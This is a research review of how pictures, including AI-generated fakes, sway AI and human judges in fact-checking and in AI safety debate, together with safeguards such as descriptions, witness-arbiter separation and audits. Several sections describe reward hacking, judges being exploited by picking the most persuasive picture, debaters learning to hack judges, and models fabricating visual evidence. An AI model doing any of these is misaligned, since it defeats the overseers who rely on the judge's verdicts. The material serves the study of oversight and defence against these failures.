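Participants rated a picture's realism before they read its headline, so they can't have called it realistic just because they believed the headline. But belief in the headline could have influenced their evidence ratings. Participants also saw every headline with its picture when they first rated their belief, so the experiment doesn't show how much the pictures added to their belief.

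Participants could reasonably treat a realistic image as a sign that its headline was true, because every real photograph in the experiment accompanied a true headline. But the most realistic fakes could mislead participants who did so.

Examining the pictures first may have reduced people's belief in the false headlines. A separate group of 150 people, who did not rate the pictures first, gave these headlines an average belief rating of 4.41, compared with 4.14 in the main experiment. Belief in true headlines was almost the same in both groups. Guo and colleagues treat the result as preliminary because the difference is small and they recruited the two groups separately.

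Explicit corrections had a much larger effect. When the researchers told participants which headlines were false, average belief in those headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13. After the corrections, neither a picture's realism nor the evidence it seemed to provide predicted belief.

### Can AI judges tell generated images from real ones?

In *SYNCRED-BENCH*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AI-generated images that look like trustworthy evidence, a quality they call synthetic credibility. They used OpenAI's GPT Image 2 to make 600 images, including official notices, receipts, exam papers and news screenshots. Some imitated scans or photographs of a screen. For comparison, they collected 450 real images of the same kinds.

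Fifteen VLMs and six specialised detectors judged whether each image was AI-generated. Twenty university students judged a sample of 100 generated and 100 real images, with five students per image.

The last column of the table shows how much a verdict of "real" should raise the odds that an image is genuine. It is the share of real images that the judge called real, divided by the share of generated images that it called real.

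| Judge | Generated images flagged | Real images wrongly flagged | Weight of a "real" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive AI (commercial detector) | 75.2% | 0.9% | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 4.0% | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.3% | 2.2% | 2.2 |
| Students, by majority vote | 63.0% | 27.0% | 2.0 |
| Students, individually | 60.2% | 35.8% | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 86.3% | 79.6% | 1.5 |
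| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 0.4% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5% | 2.4% | 1.1 |

When GPT-5.4 called an image real, that was almost no evidence that the image was real, because it also called 88.5% of the fakes real. Its rarer verdict of "AI-generated" was stronger evidence, since it was about five times as likely to give that verdict to a fake as to a real image. Llama caught the most fakes of any vision-language model, but only because it flagged most of the real images too.

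On average, the VLMs flagged 31.2% of the generated images and 17.1% of the real ones. When Yang and colleagues allowed each model to flag at most 5% of real images, the average detection rate fell to 10.5%. Under the same limit, the three commercial detectors averaged 57.6% and the three open ones less than 5%.

VLMs also struggle with photographs of objects. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as photographs of dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Six image generators each made a counterpart to every photograph, for a total of 1,200 generated images. Four VLMs judged all 1,400 images, and 136 people without specialist training each judged ten real and ten generated ones.

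People were right 64.8% of the time. They mistook 34.6% of the generated images for real ones and 35.8% of the real images for generated ones. The vision-language models never called a real photograph generated in 800 judgments, but they identified only 32% (GPT-5.1) to 58% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the generated images.

Tan and colleagues call this a conservative bias, meaning the models judge an image to be real unless they find strong signs that it is fake. In a dispute, this bias favours whoever submits a fake image. The researchers suggest that training may penalise models for calling real images fake, but they did not test this.

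Some of the models could distinguish the images better than their verdicts suggest. The researchers combined each verdict with the judge's stated confidence to score how synthetic each image looked. Gemini 3 Flash scored a generated image above a real one 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 also did better than people on this measure. These models therefore miss fakes partly because they are biased toward answering "real", and a lower threshold for saying "synthetic" would catch more fakes.

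Detection rates varied widely by generator. The VLMs caught an average of 97.6% of images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 5.9% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. People caught 93.0% and 48.5%, respectively.

Suppose a VLM screens the footbridge photograph, and half the people who make the false claim and have no real barrier to photograph would generate a picture of one. Without screening, the photograph's likelihood ratio is 1. If the fakes come from Qwen-Image-Plus and the VLM catches them at the average rate, a photograph that passes has a ratio of 2.9, almost as high as if nobody fabricated pictures. If they come from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the ratio is 1.04. The judge usually doesn't know which generator a dishonest person would have used, so it has little basis for deciding how much weight to give a photograph that passes.

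The models' stated confidence was not a good guide to their accuracy either. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when its confidence was 5 out of 7, but 29% of the time when it was 7. This is partly because six in seven images were synthetic, so a confident "real" was usually wrong. The model would look better calibrated on a set of mostly real photographs.

Using several models as a panel would help less than one might hope because they often miss the same images. All four missed 38.8% of generated images, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent. People's errors overlapped much less with the models' errors, but most people and most models were both wrong on 15.2% of images.

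Both experiments may overestimate how well judges would do in ordinary use, because the researchers told the judges to look for AI-generated images. A judge asked whether a bridge closed may never consider that a photo of the closure could be AI-generated. But it might also have other information about the claim, which the judges in these experiments lacked.

Knowing where an image came from also doesn't settle whether its message is true. Yang and colleagues point out that a generated notice can state a fact, while a real photograph can mislead. *EviScene* (2026) addresses the harder problem of judging the message, using 10,174 images labelled by whether evidence supports or refutes what they show. For all five models compared on both methods, a system that gathered outside evidence gave better-supported verdicts on the test set than judging the image directly.

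### Mistaking the look of evidence for evidence

When the VLMs that Yang and colleagues tested judged a fake to be real, 66.1% of their explanations mentioned its structured layout or template, and 61.1% mentioned the conventions of an interface or screenshot. One model accepted a fake notice postponing an exam because its typography, layout and paper texture were consistent with a printed notice. Such details once took some skill to fake. When a generator reproduces them reliably, they are almost as common in fakes as in real documents, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

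The researchers acknowledge that a model's explanation may not reveal the true cause of its verdict. They also compared images with different simulated signs of copying. Some signs made fakes harder for the models to detect, others made them easier to detect, and plain compression made almost no difference. This suggests the models respond to how an image seems to have reached them. The comparison is imperfect because some signs appeared more often with certain kinds of document.

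Models often accept images as real without mentioning anything specific to them. In the study by Tan and colleagues, 96% of GPT-5.1's explanations for "real" verdicts used stock phrases, such as natural textures or no visible signs of AI, compared with only 14% of people's explanations. An AI model classified all the explanations, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

One generated image showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. All four models classified it as real, with a confidence of 6 or 7 out of 7. A human participant rejected it, reasoning that nobody would serve burnt food with good tomatoes. The models checked the picture for flaws, while the participant considered whether such a scene was likely to exist, which is closer to what the denominator of the likelihood ratio measures.

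People also rejected 51.3% of the real receipts, often because of creases and warping that are normal in thermal paper. An AI judge that made the same mistake would give genuine evidence too little weight.

VLMs can also rate a fake as highly credible when they are not asked where it came from. In *False Claims, Credible Images*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had people and VLMs rate the credibility of generated images of false claims from 1 to 5. The images imitated formats such as newspaper pages and chat records. Twenty people each rated 100 images. Seven VLMs gave an average rating of about 4.1 to the images that GPT Image 2 had made from plain prompts. People's ratings varied between formats in a similar way to the VLMs' ratings.

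These ratings don't show that the images deceived the VLMs. The models were instructed to rate how convincing a typical viewer would find each image, so a model could give a high rating to an image it would judge to be false. There were also no real images for comparison.

Appearance matters even when an image is openly generated and the judge only has to rate how well it follows instructions. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Fooling the LVLM Judges* that cosmetic changes to such images could raise VLM judges' scores.

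### Treating a relevant picture as support

A judge can overvalue a genuine picture too, by assuming that it supports a message because it shows something the message mentions. Park and Kim (2025) tested this in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, using 562 pairs of images and messages from an existing dataset. Each message urged people to do something, such as get rid of unnecessary electronic devices. For each pair, four people had agreed that the image was clearly persuasive or that it was clearly unpersuasive.

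Four vision-language models correctly labelled 89% to 99% of the persuasive images, but they also labelled between 44% (GPT-5) and 61% (Qwen2.5-VL) of the unpersuasive ones as persuasive.

The models seemed to treat certain cues as enough to judge an image persuasive. Images that showed an object from the message, such as an electronic device, were more likely to persuade people, so the cue was useful. But among images that people found unpersuasive, such an object made three of the four models more likely to give the wrong answer. The models also tended to favour images that contained people, which made no clear difference to the human ratings.

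These error rates don't apply to fact-checking, because persuading someone to throw out old devices is different from proving a factual claim. But a fact-checking judge with a similar tendency might accept any photograph of a barrier as proof that the bridge closed.

Explaining the cues to the models helped a little. Park and Kim told the models about one cue at a time, such as colour or the presence of people, and said that its effect depends on context. This reduced the share of unpersuasive images that the models called persuasive by 4 to 9 percentage points on average, depending on the cue. Explaining all nine cues at once reduced it by only one point.

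Naming the relevant objects in the image made all four models slightly worse overall. Asking them to reason step by step improved two of the models and made the other two worse.

In a further test, the researchers gave the models written explanations of how an object in the image contributed to its persuasiveness. When they removed the parts that identified the object and connected it to the message, leaving only the final judgment, accuracy improved in all four models. This fits the pseudo-evidence account, in which a picture helps someone think up support for a claim. The test doesn't show that this happens when a model reasons freely, because the researchers supplied the explanations.

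## What happens in a debate when one side can show the judge a picture?

In a debate, an opponent can object to a misleading picture before the judge rules, which might protect an AI judge from pictures that would otherwise sway it. But no published experiment appears to have tested this by letting only one side show a picture that proves nothing. When researchers have run debates about images, both sides have used the same image.

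The other evidence is indirect, from studies of how well weak judges use debates and of what models learn when training rewards them for a high score.

### How debate and consultancy work

Developers train many AI models on people's ratings of their answers, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate for questions that are too hard for the judge to answer alone. It has four steps:

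1. Two models receive the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, in which they can attack each other's claims.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. During training, the winner gains a reward at the loser's expense.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of passports but can follow each step.

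A judge can even settle questions far beyond its own ability. Suppose Alice gives a wrong count of the primes below some enormous number. Bob asks for her counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. At least one of those must also be wrong, so Bob picks a half she got wrong and they split it again. Eventually they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

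The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy to see whether having an opponent helps the judge. In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer with nobody arguing for the other, and the judge can ask it questions before deciding. In many experiments, the consultant argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, explain that this simulates a worst case of training on human feedback, in which people can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

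### The first debates about images

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both saw the whole image, but the judge, a small image classifier trained on random pixels, saw only the pixels they revealed, one per turn.

The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, even though it had to beat all nine possible lies to win. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy on random pixels was 48.2% and the honest debater's win rate was 85.2%. The liar had to name its false digit in advance, and without that rule the honest debater's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%.

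The liar could show only true pixels, but it could choose ones that gave a false impression. The honest debater could respond by showing another part of the picture. When the liar won, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them. An honest debater couldn't prove that a 5 was not an 8 by pointing to the gap where the 8's line would be.

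They also stress that debate works only if the material debaters reveal "cannot be a lie". Two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody shows the coin. Real pixels from a shared image meet this condition, but a picture supplied by one debater may not.

Kenton and colleagues later compared debate and consultancy on nine sets of questions, including one of college-level questions with images. On that set, the judge and the debaters were all Gemini 1.5 Pro and all saw the image, so the debaters had no more information or ability than the judge.

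The judge was significantly less accurate with consultancy than with debate or on its own. Debate and answering alone did not differ significantly (p = 0.11). Consultancy was at a disadvantage because a judge that tends to believe the consultant will usually be wrong when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer. But when Kenton and colleagues looked only at cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself, judges were about as likely to accept its wrong answers as its right ones.

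### A judge that cannot see the image

Adhikari and Lapata never showed the judge the image. Four VLMs, each with about 7 billion parameters, answered questions from three benchmarks covering perception, mathematics and college-level subjects. When two models disagreed, each defended its own answer over two rounds. The judge, a text-only model, then read their arguments and each debater's description of the image, and chose an answer.

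The table shows how often the final answer was right on the questions where the named model disagreed with another.

| Model | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |

On average, accuracy rose from 42% to 53% with consultancy and to 59% with debate, so consultancy, which has no opponent, achieved about two-thirds of debate's gain. The judge had 32 billion parameters and was trained in step-by-step reasoning, so it may have been better at reasoning than the models it was judging, even though it couldn't process images. For Qwen2.5-VL, the most accurate debater, debate improved accuracy barely more than consultancy did.

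The judge's explanations were also useful for training. Adhikari and Lapata fine-tuned two VLMs on reasoning from the debates and tested them on a benchmark not used in that training. Average accuracy rose from 45.3% to 52.1% for an older model and from 63.2% to 67.5% for LLaVA-OneVision. Training on reasoning from consultancy instead lowered the older model's accuracy to 43.4%.

A judge that can't see the image can't be swayed by its presence. We don't know how much accuracy is lost by hiding it, because Adhikari and Lapata didn't run the same debates with a judge that could see the image. In the reading tasks that Kenton and colleagues used, every judge did best when it read the source article itself instead of relying on debaters' quotations, which suggests that hiding the image could greatly reduce accuracy. However, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge of image questions fell by only one percentage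 point when it couldn't see the image, so the loss may be small for judges that hardly use what they see.

A judge that can't see the image also has to rely on the debaters' descriptions. In one published example, the judge rejected a debater's count of the cars in an image because that debater had described only clouds and sky. The judge can catch a debater that contradicts itself in this way, but Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model could still mislead the judge with an invented description that is consistent.

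### Debaters that mark up a shared image

The closest experiment to a debate with pictures is *Debate with Images*, by Fang, Hou and colleagues. Judges had to decide whether a model had deceived a user about an image, for instance by praising a beach in a promotional text while ignoring visible pollution. The debaters could enlarge parts of the image, draw on it or mark distances, and the judges saw the results along with the original. The researchers compared this with a debate in words alone.

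| Model | Debate in words | Debate with marked images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.9% | 82.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.0% | 77.3% |

The percentages measure agreement with human labels. All four models did better with the marked images, by two to six percentage points. On a second dataset about the safety of answers, the marked images helped two models and made the other two slightly less accurate. Those two also became less well calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was a worse guide to how often they were right. GPT-4o's calibration error rose from 0.08 to 0.14, and Qwen's from 0.13 to 0.22.

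An enlarged view of the rubbish on a beach is evidence, so a judge should respond to it. The results show that debaters can use pictures to draw a judge's attention to evidence. They provide little evidence about decorative pictures, because the debaters' pictures all came from the image in dispute and either side could produce its own.

### How well weak judges use a debate

An opponent protects a judge only if the judge uses the opponent's arguments well. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with text debates about ten little-known technologies. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges gave an answer before and after reading the debate.

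Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, percentages consistent with a group of 92 people. The researchers had balanced the groups so that about half the judges would start with a false belief. Consultancy did not help, as accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The results for AI judges were mixed. In a version where the researchers did not prompt the judges to hold false beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79%, though not quite significantly. Both had less room to improve than the people did, but most of the other settings brought no comparable gain either, including those with prompted false beliefs.

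*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies debates in which one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem and a second model, the critic, could agree or object. The judge saw the whole problem. Compared with consultancy, which has no critic, debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings and made no clear difference in the other two.

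In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had joined the debate. It summarised the critic's objection as testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds for pictures, a judge might note that "the opponent disputes the photograph" without working out whether the opponent is right.

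Human judges can be manipulated too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments with jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an emphasis on early information. These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

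That is a directional bias of the kind a picture might cause. If the judges would otherwise have been evenly split, it corresponds to a shift of about 0.35 in log-odds. The estimate probably overstates the effect of ordinary slanted writing, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges. The opponent's statements also stayed the same, so nobody pointed out the jargon or the fallacies.

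Such biases are more likely to ruin debate if they are consistent. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showing that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Debaters can learn to exploit a systematic error because the same tactic works every time, whereas with random errors a tactic may work in one debate and fail in the next. Voudouris and colleagues call this exploitation judge hacking and suggest that juries of varied judges could reduce it. When Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of jury, weighted voting raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but none of the juries significantly improved the AI judges' accuracy.

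### A simple model of one unfair picture

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a judge gives the honest side of a debate a 70% chance of being right (0.85 in log-odds). The other side then shows a decorative picture, which moves the judge towards that side by 0.32 in log-odds, as in the sunny footbridge example. The honest side's chance falls to 63% (0.53 in log-odds). If the honest side also shows an equally effective picture, the two effects cancel and the judge returns to 70%.

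A push of 0.16, about the size King-Nyberg measured in people, would lower the honest side's probability only to 67%. Even at 63%, a judge that picks the likelier side would still choose the honest one. A push of 0.32 reverses the ruling only when the honest side's probability would otherwise have been between 50% and 58%. But if developers use the judge's probability as the reward in training, the push changes the reward in every debate.

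Now suppose that pictures have no consistent effect, as in the idiom experiment by Omar and colleagues, so that some help the side that shows them and others hurt it. Suppose also that each picture's effect is drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.32. A debater who picks a picture at random gains nothing on average, but a debater who tests several on a copy of the judge and submits the one that works best can gain an advantage.

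| Pictures tried | Average push from the best one (log-odds) | Honest side's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.49 | 59% |
| 100 | 0.80 | 51% |

The debater gains more from choosing among ten pictures than from the directional bias. If the judge has both faults, showing the best of ten pictures brings the honest side down to about 51%.

These results depend on several assumptions:

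- The pictures have a likelihood ratio of 1.
- A picture's effect in log-odds is the same however strong the arguments are.
- The effects of different pictures are independent of each other.
- The judge reacts to a given picture in the same way each time.
- The honest side shows no picture and doesn't reply to the other side's.

The fourth assumption matters most for the debater who tries many pictures. If the variation is only randomness between runs, a picture that did well in testing will do no better than any other in the real debate, and the honest side stays at 70%. If half the variance comes from the picture and half from the run, using the best of ten pictures lowers the honest side to about 65%. Omar and colleagues' results don't show how much of the variation in an AI judge's response to pictures would come from each.

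The fifth assumption can fail in the honest side's favour. If both debaters choose from ten pictures, their advantages cancel on average. Kenton and colleagues saw something consistent with this when they had each debater write four versions of every argument and submit the one that a model considered most persuasive. Judges were about as accurate as when debaters wrote only one version. But both sides had the same choice, so this doesn't show what would happen if only one side could choose.

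In practice, one side may have more pictures to choose from. An honest debater that uses only real photographs might find ten, while an opponent willing to generate pictures could try a hundred. Under the same assumptions, the honest side would then fall to about 63%.

### How training on verdicts could enlarge a small bias

Suppose a model in training attaches a decorative picture in 5% of its debates. When it argues for the wrong answer, its average reward is 37% with a picture and 30% without. Averaged over all these debates, the bias adds only about a third of a percentage point to its reward, which a developer could easily miss. But training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. The model may come to attach a picture every time, which would raise the gain to seven points, and then learn which pictures work best on this judge.

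Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a higher reward without doing the task better. Yao, Wang and colleagues studied it in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using VLMs that had to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. The simplest reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. A much larger model then assessed the quality of the responses.

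With this reward, 42.6% of the smallest model's responses counted as hacking, compared with 48.1% in the version of the task with ambiguous questions. For the largest model, the first figure was only 18.3%, but 54.9% of its responses were worse than before the training. In several settings, hacking was even more common among responses whose reward had gone up, which suggests that the training created new failures as well as leaving old ones in place.

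Some of the models learned to make up visual evidence. In one example, a model answered a question about a chart correctly but supported its answer with details that weren't in the chart. Adding a reward for visual evidence increased hacking when the reward was based only on keywords. For the smallest model, the hacking rate rose from 25.5% with a reward based only on the answer to 27.7% with the keyword reward added. But on chart questions, hacking fell when a VLM checked the evidence against the image.

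These experiments had no debaters, and the models wrote text instead of attaching pictures. The rewards in the refusal task also came from fixed rules, which may be easier to exploit than a judge's verdict. The study therefore supports the general idea that training finds and amplifies flaws in the scoring, but it doesn't show that a judge's response to decorative pictures is such a flaw.

Training through debate may resist this better than other methods, because the opponent gains by exposing a trick. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports less reward hacking with debate than with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. Its authors still expect that, with current models and methods, debaters will learn to hack the judge by default unless developers restrict what the debaters can do. Carro and colleagues describe another experiment, by Wells and colleagues (2026),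 in which debate training with a weaker judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge.

If one model plays both sides in training, it may also learn to attach pictures when it is right. The pictures' effects on the judge then cancel out, provided that true and false answers are equally easy to illustrate. The debaters would still have learned to put effort into pictures that don't help the judge tell which answer is true.

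### Can the opponent explain the picture away?

An honest debater can reply that the photograph of the sunny footbridge is years old and would look the same whether or not the town later closed the bridge. This reply is short, true and easy to follow, and if the judge accepts it, the picture should no longer sway the decision. Irving and colleagues also suggest telling judges to punish misleading behaviour that the other side exposes. Under that rule, a debater could lose for using a decorative picture.

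No published debate experiment appears to have tested such a reply, but findings from other settings are somewhat encouraging. When Guo and colleagues told people which headlines were false, the realism of the pictures no longer predicted belief. A one-line warning that a robot's log might be wrong almost stopped false logs from changing GPT-6.1 Sol's verdicts.

Less encouragingly, pictures changed the judges' labels in the idiom experiment even though the judges were instructed to disregard them. Mock jurors, too, often use evidence that a judge has told them to ignore. A decorative picture may be especially hard to rebut because it contains no claim. A judge could agree that the photograph proves nothing and still find the claim beside it easier to accept. Replying also takes up space, since 25 words about a photograph would use a quarter of a turn in debates like those of Carro and colleagues.

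A fabricated picture is a harder case, because the opponent first has to recognise it as a fake. Even four different VLMs all missed the same 38.8% of generated images in tests by Tan and colleagues, and the two debaters are often copies of one model. An opponent that suspects a fake may still be unable to prove it, and the debate then resembles the argument about a coin that nobody has shown.

Researchers could test whether a reply can counter a decorative picture by adding such a picture to existing debates. The judge would rule on each debate in four versions: without the picture, with the picture attached to one side's argument, with the picture and a reply explaining that it proves nothing, and with the picture and a reply of the same length about something else. The last version is necessary because any extra statement might help the opponent. Each side would have the picture in half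 the runs, so researchers could also see whether the reply makes judges too harsh on a debater who is right but has attached the picture.

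## Which safeguards hold an AI judge to what an image shows?

A debater's reply can correct a misleading picture only after the judge has seen it, but developers can also act earlier. They can decide in advance whether the judge needs the picture, replace it with a description, or tell the judge to ignore it. They can have one model report what the image shows before another reads the arguments. They can also audit a judge to measure how much pictures influence its decisions.

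Most evidence on these safeguards comes from accuracy tests. A judge can become more accurate and still respond to decorative pictures, so higher accuracy doesn't show that a safeguard stops images from persuading the judge.

### Telling the judge to ignore the image

An instruction costs one sentence in the prompt, but it did not stop pictures from changing the judges' labels in the idiom experiment.

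Instructions have worked better against misleading text. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, gave six models 499 images of odd scenes, each with a sentence that described an ordinary scene. One image, for example, showed salt as the coffee sweetener, but its sentence mentioned sugar. The standard prompt already told the models to trust the image if the two conflicted, yet OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored only 7.9%. A strong instruction to discard conflicting text raised its score to 57.3%, and a warning that the text might be fabricated raised it to 48.5%.

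Instructions can also do harm. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 220 web-browsing tasks. When one agent, built on Google's Gemini, was told not to rely on its own knowledge, the share of English tasks on which it gave a useful answer backed by what it had seen fell from 55.7% to 48.6%.

### Replacing the image with a description

A judge that reads a description can't react to the image itself. Nam and colleagues used this approach to decide whether a web agent had completed its task, whether it had seen the evidence it needed, and whether that evidence supported its answer. The judging has three steps:

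1. A model lists what each screenshot shows, including text, icons, colours and the contents of photographs. Its instructions forbid it to compare the list with the agent's answer or to decide whether the agent succeeded.
2. The judge matches each claim in the answer, and each piece of required evidence, to items on the list.
3. The judge rules, using only the listed items as evidence.

Rulings based on the lists agreed with human annotators on 89% to 97% of runs, depending on the run's length. When the same model judged the screenshots directly, it agreed with them 58% to 72% of the time.

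Descriptions probably help because the judge has many screenshots to process, which has little to do with persuasion. If it receives dozens at once, it has to shrink them and loses detail. If it views them in batches, it loses track of the whole run. A judge looking at a single photograph has neither problem, so it may gain much less from a description.

Descriptions also leave out details. In one case, an agent recommended a piece of furniture for its round tabletop and slim legs, which the product photograph plainly showed. The list omitted both features, and all three judge models tested failed to give the agent full credit. The main judge agreed with people on 95% of tasks that depended on matching the user's words to a website's labels, but on only 86% of those that depended on visual cues.

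Text is not automatically neutral either, as the descriptions in the celebrity experiments showed. A description can also suggest something that the picture does not. For example, "a footbridge with no barrier" sounds like evidence that the bridge is open, although the photograph may be years old. A safer description would add that the photograph's date is unknown.

### Deciding first whether the judge needs the image

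*Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* tests something like Rule 403 exclusion in automated fact-checking. Adding images lowered accuracy in all four models tested, even when professional fact-checkers had chosen the images. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 62.7% with text alone to 62.0% with the fact-checkers' images and 59.6% with images from an automatic search.

The proposed system uses two models. An analyser reads the claim, the text evidence and the image, then writes a short assessment of whether the image is necessary. A verifier receives the same three inputs and the assessment, then gives the verdict. The researchers compared this system with simpler arrangements, using evidence chosen by fact-checkers.

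| What the verifier receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every image, with no assessment | 56.3% |
| Only images the analyser considers necessary | 57.4% |
| Every image, with a "necessary" or "unnecessary" label | 59.9% |
| Every image, with a written assessment | 61.2% |

Removing images, the closest equivalent to excluding evidence in court, improved the verifier's performance by about one percentage point. Giving it written advice improved performance by about five points, even though it still saw the image. Jurors, by contrast, often fail to follow such guidance.

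Exclusion may have helped so little partly because the analyser often misjudged which images mattered. It was right on 76.8% of 112 images that two people had labelled, while calling every image unnecessary would have been right on 71.4%.

The written assessments may also have helped for reasons unrelated to the image, because they discuss the text evidence too. In one example, the assessment cited the text's mention of coffee residue in a wartime bomber found in the jungle, which was most of what the verifier needed to accept the claim. The verifier called too many claims false without assessments, correctly accepting 205 true claims compared with 457 when it had them. Assessments also improved its results on false claims and on claims with too little evidence, so the gain didn't come only from labeling more claims true.

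The system took 1.53 seconds per claim, compared with 0.11 for the verifier alone. It spent nearly all the extra time writing the assessment.

### Keeping the account of the image apart from the text

Lai and Huang propose a method to keep the sentence accompanying an image from influencing how a model reads the image. One call to the model, the witness, receives the image and the question but not the sentence, and outputs a report of what the image shows with a confidence score. A second call, the arbiter, receives the question, the sentence and the report, but not the image. It is instructed to favour the report when the witness's confidence is above 0.7 and is allowed to rely on the sentence when confidence is below 0.4.

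To find out how much the separation itself mattered, the researchers also ran a version in which the witness could read the misleading sentence.

| Model | Image and sentence together | Witness sees the sentence | Witness doesn't see the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
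| Kimi K2.5 | 49.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

Much of the improvement came from working in two stages. Hiding the sentence from the witness added 20.5 points for GPT-5.1 and less than ten for the other models, except Kimi K2.5, which did worse. Qwen3-Instruct did best with no separation.

The arbiter was essential too. When the researchers scored GPT-5.1's witness reports as final answers, accuracy was only 49.7%. A simpler alternative, a single call that listed the visual and textual evidence separately before answering, reached 73.5%. The full method took about one and a half times as long as an ordinary answer.

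The size of these gains depends heavily on the test. When GPT-4o wrote new misleading sentences for 100 of the images, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% without any safeguard and 85.0% with separation. The other three models tested on these sentences did better without separation.

The questions may also exaggerate the problem. Several published examples are about what is usual, such as which utensil people typically use to eat soup. The picture for that question shows a fork, and "fork" counts as the right answer, but a model that says "spoon" has arguably answered the question as written. Even with no misleading sentence, GPT-5.1 scored only 26.3%, so the method may work partly by signaling that the expected answer is the one in the picture.

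Like BIRCH, this safeguard is designed for judges that neglect images, and it could make a judge more vulnerable to fabricated images. If a generated photograph of the footbridge showed a barrier, a witness would accurately report it, and the arbiter, following its instructions, would favour that report over text saying the bridge was open. Lai and Huang themselves warn against always preferring the image, because images can be deceptive.

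### Testing whether the judge changes its mind for the right reason

An audit can show whether a judge needs correcting, but it doesn't correct the judge. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the principle for such tests: a judge should keep its verdict when only the presentation of the evidence changes, and change it when the facts change.

One test used simple grid worlds, in which an agent might have to fetch a key or open doors in a certain order. The simulator records exactly what happened, so the correct verdict is always known. Each successful run had a counterpart in which a small change to the world made the same sequence of actions fail. The test also presented the same run in different ways, such as combining all the frames into one picture or showing them as separate images.

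A judge can pass the presentation test and still be poor at telling successful runs from failed ones. In one set of tests, GPT-5.4 gave the same verdicts in both layouts only because it rejected almost every run, including 94% of the successful ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B accepted 67% of successful runs in each layout, but whenever it accepted a successful run, it failed to reject the matching failure.

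Other judges' verdicts varied with the layout. GPT-4o accepted 28% of successful runs when the images were shown as composites and 78% when they were shown separately. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 18 runs, and the prompts also differed between layouts, so the layout may not explain the whole difference.

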